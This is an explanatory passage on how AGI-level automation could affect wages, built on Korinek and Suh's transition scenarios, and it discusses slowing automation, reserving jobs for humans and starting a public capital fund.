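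| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with the same capital | Wage with twice the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

If machines go from doing 61% of tasks to 80% overnight, wages fall by more than half. If the change takes long enough for the country to double its capital, wages end up 19% higher than at the start. This is a reason to automate slowly that doesn't depend on workers retraining or retiring. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh, concludes in a later version of its abstract that if automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever.

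But the last row is the same in both columns. Once machines can do everything, no amount of investment saves wages. A 20-year transition to AGI would therefore give people about two decades to save, retire and change who owns the machines, but the labour market still couldn't support them afterwards.

Korinek and Suh found two ways to keep wages up even then. Society could automate more slowly than the technology allows, which would help workers but give up a growing share of output. It could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. Gates has proposed doing this on a larger scale. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing in the model. Both policies would have to be permanent, and people would have to keep paying for human work after machines could do it more cheaply.

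Korinek and Suh's model may be too optimistic about investment. When they added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peaked after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. The model may also be too pessimistic about new work, because it treats every future job as a new mixture of existing tasks. Autor and Thompson put more weight on kinds of expertise that nobody has thought of yet, though they don't rule out that human labour will lose its value.

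Output grows rapidly in both AGI scenarios. In the baseline scenario, it grows by 18% a year once wages have collapsed. The average household in the model owns an average share of the capital, so it gets much richer even without a decent wage. Most real households own little capital, which is a strong reason to start a public fund early, even though its first dividends would be small.

The burst of automation is the hardest scenario to plan for because, in its third or fourth year, a government would see wages collapsing just as they do in the aggressive AGI scenario. Workers need support for several years in the burst scenario, until wages recover, but in the AGI scenario they need a different source of income permanently. Korinek's overview, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), concludes that policy has to be able to adapt. That could mean starting with payments that Congress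 reviews every few years, and also building up the public fund in case wages never recover.
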